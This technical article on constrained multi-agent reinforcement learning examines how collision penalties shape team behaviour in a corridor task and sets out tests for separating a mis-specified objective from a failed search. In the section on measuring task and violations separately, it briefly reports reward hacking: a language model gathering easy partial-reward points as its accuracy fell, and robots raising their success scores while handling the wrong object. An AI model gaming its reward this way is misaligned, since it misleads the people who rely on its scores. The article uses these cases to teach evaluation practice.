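| RMACPO | Limit | 87% (7.7) | 0% (23.5) | 0% (38.2) |
| RMAPPO | Penalty | 96% (10.4) | 6% (13.9) | 0% (38.1) |

The penalised teams did well with three agents, so a fixed penalty does not always make a team abandon its task. With nine agents, they failed in every test and had many collisions, so they were not waiting safely away from their goals. RMACPO did no better despite its explicit limit, so the type of safety term cannot be the only cause of the failures.

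SS-MARL and InforMARL are the closest pair, since both use graph neural networks and have the same observation and communication range. With six agents, SS-MARL succeeded in 93% of tests and InforMARL in 52%, and SS-MARL had about a third as many collisions. The two algorithms differ in other ways, including how they update their policies, so the penalty may not account for the whole gap.

Rewards that failed to converge also suggest a problem with the search, because the team did not settle on any behaviour. The heavier penalty may have shifted the optimum too, but Du and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

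### When a collision ends the episode

Some designers go further and stop the episode as soon as agents collide. *IMAGINE* (2026), a study of agents that explore indoor spaces together, tested this with a collision penalty of −3. The agents learned to stop moving, although the researchers had expected them to learn to avoid collisions and navigate better.

Ending the episode increases the effective penalty for a collision, because the team also loses whatever it would have earned in the remaining time. A team that could still earn 10 points, for example, would lose 13 points in total by colliding. The test combined this loss with the explicit penalty, so it does not show which of the two stopped the agents.

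The penalty drew on earlier work with a single agent, which does not have to avoid other agents that are still learning to move. The study does not show whether the team got stuck at a local optimum or whether the penalty made standing still the best policy for agents that could not avoid collisions entirely.

A heavy penalty had the opposite effect in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a group of drones tries to catch an evading drone in a net. The researchers found that mild penalties for collisions between pursuers made them slower to learn useful ways to spread out, so they ended the episode after such a collision and added a large penalty.

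Contact between a pursuer's body and the evader had milder consequences. The episode continued, and both drones received a gradual penalty, so the pursuers could learn to avoid contact bit by bit while still concentrating on catching the evader with the net.

The difference makes sense because pursuers do not need to be close to each other. By spreading out, they avoid collisions and cut off more escape routes, so a heavy penalty for hitting each other pushes them towards better tactics. They do need to get close to the evader, so a heavy penalty for touching it could discourage the chase. Corridor is more like the second case, since the agents can reach their goals only by going through the place where contact is most likely.

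## How to check that training reached the intended optimum

The Corridor experiment left open whether the penalised teams had a wrong objective or had missed a better policy. Engineers can often settle such questions with extra measurements. The first measurements below need only recorded runs, while the later ones need new computation or training.

### Measure the task and the violations separately

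The training objective adds task cost and penalties, so very different teams can have the same total. For example, "rush" and "stay" both score 10 in the narrow doorway at β = 1. An evaluation should therefore report the task cost and the violation separately, and compare the violation with the stated limit. The relevant measure is the mean violation per episode for an average constraint, and the share of episodes with any violation for a hard constraint.

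Ramirez and colleagues describe how a requirement can be dropped without this check. Engineers who want a classifier without a fairness gap may lower the penalty weight to gain accuracy, which looks like ordinary tuning, and then report only the accuracy. A constraint that holds on the training data may also fail on new data, so the test episodes should include starting positions that the team did not train on.

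A combined score can hold steady while performance on the task gets worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model that earned points for searching, citing sources, using the right format and answering correctly. Its training score stayed near 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had learned to collect the easier points, which is visible in separate curves for each part of the score but not in the total.

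A safety score means little on its own, since a team that never moves scores 100%. Safety filters, which override an agent's unsafe actions, carry a similar risk because they can leave a team deadlocked, as Zhang and colleagues note.

Averages can also hide a member that the team has abandoned. Suppose three teams each cover two thirds of their goals on average, and each robot is equally likely to start last:

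| What the team does | Goals covered | Runs in which robots 1, 2 and 3 reach a goal | Runs with every goal covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves robot 3 behind | 67% | 100%, 100%, 0% | 0% |
| Leaves behind whichever robot starts last | 67% | 67%, 67%, 67% | 0% |
| Covers every goal in two runs out of three and none in the third | 67% | 67%, 67%, 67% | 67% |

The figures for each robot show when a team always abandons robot 3, but only the last column clearly shows when a team abandons a different robot each time. Figures for each goal are also useful, because a team may always miss the goal that is hardest to reach, whichever robot is nearest to it.

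Safety figures need the same care. Zhang and colleagues report the share of agents that stay safe throughout a run, which was 282 of 288 in the simulated Corridor. The six unsafe agents could have been spread across between two and six of the 96 runs, so the whole team stayed safe in 94% to 98% of runs.

Counting different kinds of failure separately also helps. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots that learn from a reward model, a network that scores images of their attempts, and found that the success rate can rise during training while the robot also handles the wrong object more often. The success rate alone would not reveal this problem. For a team, the separate counts could be collisions, missed goals and runs in which no agent moved.

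### Score a better policy on the training objective

These measurements can show that a team does badly, but not why. To find out, the engineer needs a reference policy, which is any policy the team can execute that respects the limit and has a lower task cost than the learned policy. The engineer then scores both on the training objective. If the reference has the lower score, the search failed to find a better policy. If the learned policy has the lower score, the objective ranks the two in the wrong order.

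Ng's *Advice for applying Machine Learning* illustrates the test with a helicopter that learns to fly in a simulator. If it flies well there but badly outdoors, the problem is in the simulator. Otherwise, the engineer compares the learned controller's value on the cost function with a human pilot's. In *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), Ng calls this the Optimization Verification test and adds that the reference only has to be better than the learned policy, not optimal. When a system makes many errors, he recommends testing each one and counting how many come from the search and how many from the scoring function. If 95% come from the scoring function, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of the errors. An engineer could run the same test on every starting position from which a team fails.

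Suppose a team at the narrow doorway has learned "stay", which has a task cost of 10 and no contacts. The reference is "orderly", which has a task cost of 9 and the two contacts that the limit allows.

| Training objective | Learned policy: stay | Reference: orderly | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, β = 1.5 | 10 | 12 | Wrong objective |
| Weighted sum, β = 0.25 | 10 | 9.5 | Failed search |
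| Linear penalty on the excess, β = 1.5 | 10 | 9 | Failed search |

With the weighted sum at β = 1.5, more training would not help, because "stay" is the optimum of that objective. With the penalty on the excess, "orderly" is the optimum, so better exploration could help. With the weighted sum at β = 0.25, the search failed and the objective is also wrong. Its optimum is "rush", with a score of 5.5, so a better search would make the robots break the limit. Evidence that the search failed therefore does not prove that the objective is right.

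A poor reference can cause the opposite mistake. In the wider doorway without noise, the robots can cross in 7 minutes without contact. Suppose the engineer doesn't know this and uses as the reference a clumsy crossing that scores 9 before penalties and has two contacts. With a penalty of 1.5 per contact, the clumsy crossing scores 12 and "stay" scores 10, so the objective appears wrong. But the crossing without contact scores 7, which makes it the optimum of both the objective and the constrained problem, so only the search failed. The test proves that the optimum has shifted only if the reference is the constrained optimum.

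If the penalty applies only above the limit, the reference always has the lower total, so the search must have failed and the engineer can skip the scoring.

The engineer must score both policies under the training conditions, as in the comparison suggested for Corridor. The agents must also be able to carry out the reference policy using only their own observations, which rules out many plans made by a central controller.

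A teaching tool described in *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows how similar the two faults can look. A single learner crosses a 25-cell grid to reach a goal worth 10 and loses 0.1 per step. Falling into a pit ends the episode and normally subtracts 10. Jueng replaced this penalty with a reward and trained the learner ten times at each of two reward values. The route values in the table are discounted.

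| Reward for the pit | Best route to the goal | Best route to a pit | Training runs that learned to enter a pit | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.38 | 4.0 | 10 of 10 | Failed search |
| 20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | 10 of 10 | Wrong objective |

The nearest pit is four steps from the start and the goal is eight, so with a pit reward of 5 the learner keeps ending its episodes before it can find the goal. Entering a pit becomes optimal only when the pit reward exceeds 7.774. Jueng admits to first mistaking the failed search for a fault in the reward.

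This grid was small enough to compute the exact optimum. For a team, the reference for comparison may have to come from hand-written rules, human operators or another training method. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests a reference that is easier to produce. The engineer takes a recorded run with bad behaviour, changes it just enough to remove the behaviour, and compares the scores of the two versions. In Corridor, one could replay the two agents that crossed and steer the third through the gap by hand.

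Some comparisons are possible before training. The same paper used the reward functions from nine publications on self-driving cars to compare two imaginary drives, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score. The paper also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher. For all nine, this crash rate was at least as high as the paper's rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, although one of the reward functions was designed for a racing game.

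One objection to a heavier collision penalty is that it could trap the learner in a local optimum where it never moves. To avoid this, the paper proposes keeping the true reward fixed but using a lighter collision penalty in training at first, then raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The paper also criticises how researchers report results. Of eight publications whose rewards included extra guidance, only three reported the total reward of the learned policies. For the other five, it is hard to tell whether bad driving came from the search or the reward.

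*CriticHack* proposes a similar check for learned rewards, in which the reward is used to score the policy's failures before any training. Most failures made little progress and scored low. Attempts on the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher, and these higher scores predicted where training would make such attempts more common.

### Bound the distance to the optimum

If nobody can find a better reference, a lower bound on the task cost limits how much better any policy could be.

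For very small problems, a computer can try every joint policy. Over three steps, an agent with two actions and two observations can face seven observation histories, including the empty one at the start. It needs an action for each, so it has 2⁷ = 128 policies, and three such agents have about 2.1 million joint policies. Trying them all at a thousandth of a second each would take about 35 minutes, but with four steps it would take about 1,100 years. Enumeration is therefore mainly useful for testing a training method on a miniature version of the task.

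It also covers only deterministic policies, and a constraint can make randomness necessary. In the single-choice version of the A-or-B example, all four deterministic policies break a constraint, but agents that randomise independently can satisfy both constraints.

For somewhat larger problems, an imaginary controller that sees the full state and chooses every agent's action gives a lower bound on the team's task cost. This controller could copy anything the team does, so its lowest task cost cannot be higher than the team's. A linear programme finds that cost. Its unknowns are how often the controller takes each combined action in each state. These frequencies must be consistent with how the environment changes and keep the expected violation within the limit.

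In the narrow doorway, the unknowns are the probabilities r, o and s of "rush", "orderly" and "stay":

minimise 4r + 9o + 10s subject to 6r + 2o ≤ 2 and r + o + s = 1, with r, o and s at least 0.

The solution is r = 1/3, o = 0 and s = 2/3, with a cost of 8, which equals the best multiplier bound from earlier. When agents see only part of the state, the multiplier bound can be tighter because it covers only policies that the team can execute, but it is also much harder to compute.

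If the team has learned "orderly", which takes 9 minutes, it is at most one minute above the constrained optimum, because no policy within the limit can take less than 8. This bound alone does not prove that 9 minutes is optimal, though in this example it is. The one-minute difference between the optimum and the bound is the duality gap, which neither further training nor a different multiplier would close.

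A multiplier bound is valid only if the algorithm finds the true minimum of the Lagrangian. A search that stops too early returns a higher value, which may exceed the constrained optimum. At λ = 0, the true minimum in the doorway is 4, from "rush". Training that gets stuck at "stay" would return 10, so the cost of 9 would seem impossible. At λ = 0.5, the same training would return 9 instead of 6, so "orderly" would seem to be proven optimal. A valid bound requires either an exact solver or a proven limit on the solver's error, which the engineer can subtract from the result.

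*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024) gives a different kind of bound, for a method in which each agent keeps its own estimates of the multipliers and repeatedly averages them with its neighbours'. The bound limits how far the constrained optimum can lie above the final value of the Lagrangian. A team stuck at a poor policy has a high Lagrangian value, so it satisfies the bound easily, and the bound does not limit how much the team is losing. The bound is also never below 1, although all costs in the problem lie between 0 and 1.

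Kahe and Kebriaei tested five agents that each chose among ten production levels in a market with ten states. The agents' multipliers converged to a common value, and the constraint violation stayed near zero as the cost fell. However, the paper does not compare the final cost with the optimum. The linear programme for this market would have a million unknowns but only about a dozen constraints, so a standard solver could probably have computed a lower bound on the cost.

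Moving robots are harder to handle. For three robots on a grid of 100 cells, each with five possible moves, the programme has 125 million unknowns and about a million equations. Each additional robot multiplies the number of unknowns by 500.

### Retrain one agent, then two

Engineers can also look for improvements directly, most simply by freezing every agent except one and retraining that agent from scratch. The frozen agents are then part of a fixed environment, so this is an ordinary single-agent problem. If the retrained agent lowers the training objective on new test episodes, the team had not even reached a Nash equilibrium.

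In Corridor, this test would suit the agent that stayed behind. Its teammates would follow their fixed, learned policies and sit on their goals, and it would have a whole training run to learn the crossing.

A team can have a poor joint policy even when no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two agents that both choose the middle action earn 2, and neither gains by switching alone, but retraining them together can raise their reward to 10. The number of pairs to test rises from three in a team of three to 45 in a team of ten and 120 in a team of 16.

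Testing pairs is not enough if an improvement requires three agents. Suppose three robots earn 10 if they lift a beam together, lose 5 if only one or two of them lift, and earn nothing if they leave it alone. If none of them lifts, no single robot or pair can improve the result. To cover every possible improvement, the engineer would have to retrain the whole team, which is the original problem.

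The result can also depend on whether the test allows changes that exceed the limit. In the power supply example, a team at (0, 1) passes the single-agent test if every change must respect the limit. It fails the test on the training objective with β = 1.5, because the first agent can increase the total from 1 to 1.5 by exceeding the limit. Testing only changes within the limit checks the policy against the constrained problem, while testing on the training objective checks how well the search optimized that objective.

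A confirmed improvement from retraining the agents proves that the original training missed the intended optimum. Finding no improvement is weaker evidence that training reached it, because the retrained agents can also get stuck in a local optimum.

### Vary the weights, seeds and starting positions

A single training run may not be typical of the method. Wu (2024) lists many things that affect results in reinforcement learning, including the random seed, the network, the method's settings, the discount rate and the starting codebase. Repeating training with small changes to these shows how much the result depends on them.

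Sudden changes of behaviour are especially worth checking. In the narrow doorway, the expected contacts drop straight from six to zero as β passes 1. A jump like this suggests that the trade-off curve has a dent, but it can also happen because training ended in a different local optimum.

To tell these causes apart, the engineer can train twice at each weight, starting once from the policy learned at the next lower weight and once from the one learned at the next higher weight. Unless two policies tie for the optimum, a perfect search would reach the same result from both starting points. In the cosine example at β = 0.75, the two runs give different results, so at least one must have failed.

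Varying the amount of noise is also useful. In the wider doorway with a heavy penalty, a little noise was enough to make "stay" the best policy. A team trained just below that level of noise could behave very differently after a small change to the simulator.

### What 16 successes in 16 runs establish

The Def-MARL drones succeeded in all 16 of their Corridor runs with three drones. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of 16 successes is (1 − p)¹⁶. This chance is 5% when

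p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

The runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 17% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The same calculation gives the limit for a different number of runs.

| Runs, all successful | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The nine successful runs with seven drones are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. The central planner with assigned goals failed in two of its 16 runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 34%.

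These limits apply only to starting positions like those in the test. If the drones later start closer together or nearer to a wall, they may fail more often. Engineers can add difficult starting positions, but they should report those results separately, because including them would change what the average measures.

The runs must also be independent, which is often untrue in simulations. For example, each method's 96 simulated Corridor runs came from only three training runs. If one training run in three produces a team that abandons a member, there is about a 30% chance that none of the three training runs will produce such a team, however many starting positions the researchers use. Testing more starting positions gives a more precise failure rate for a team that has already been trained, but estimating how often the method produces a bad team requires more training runs.
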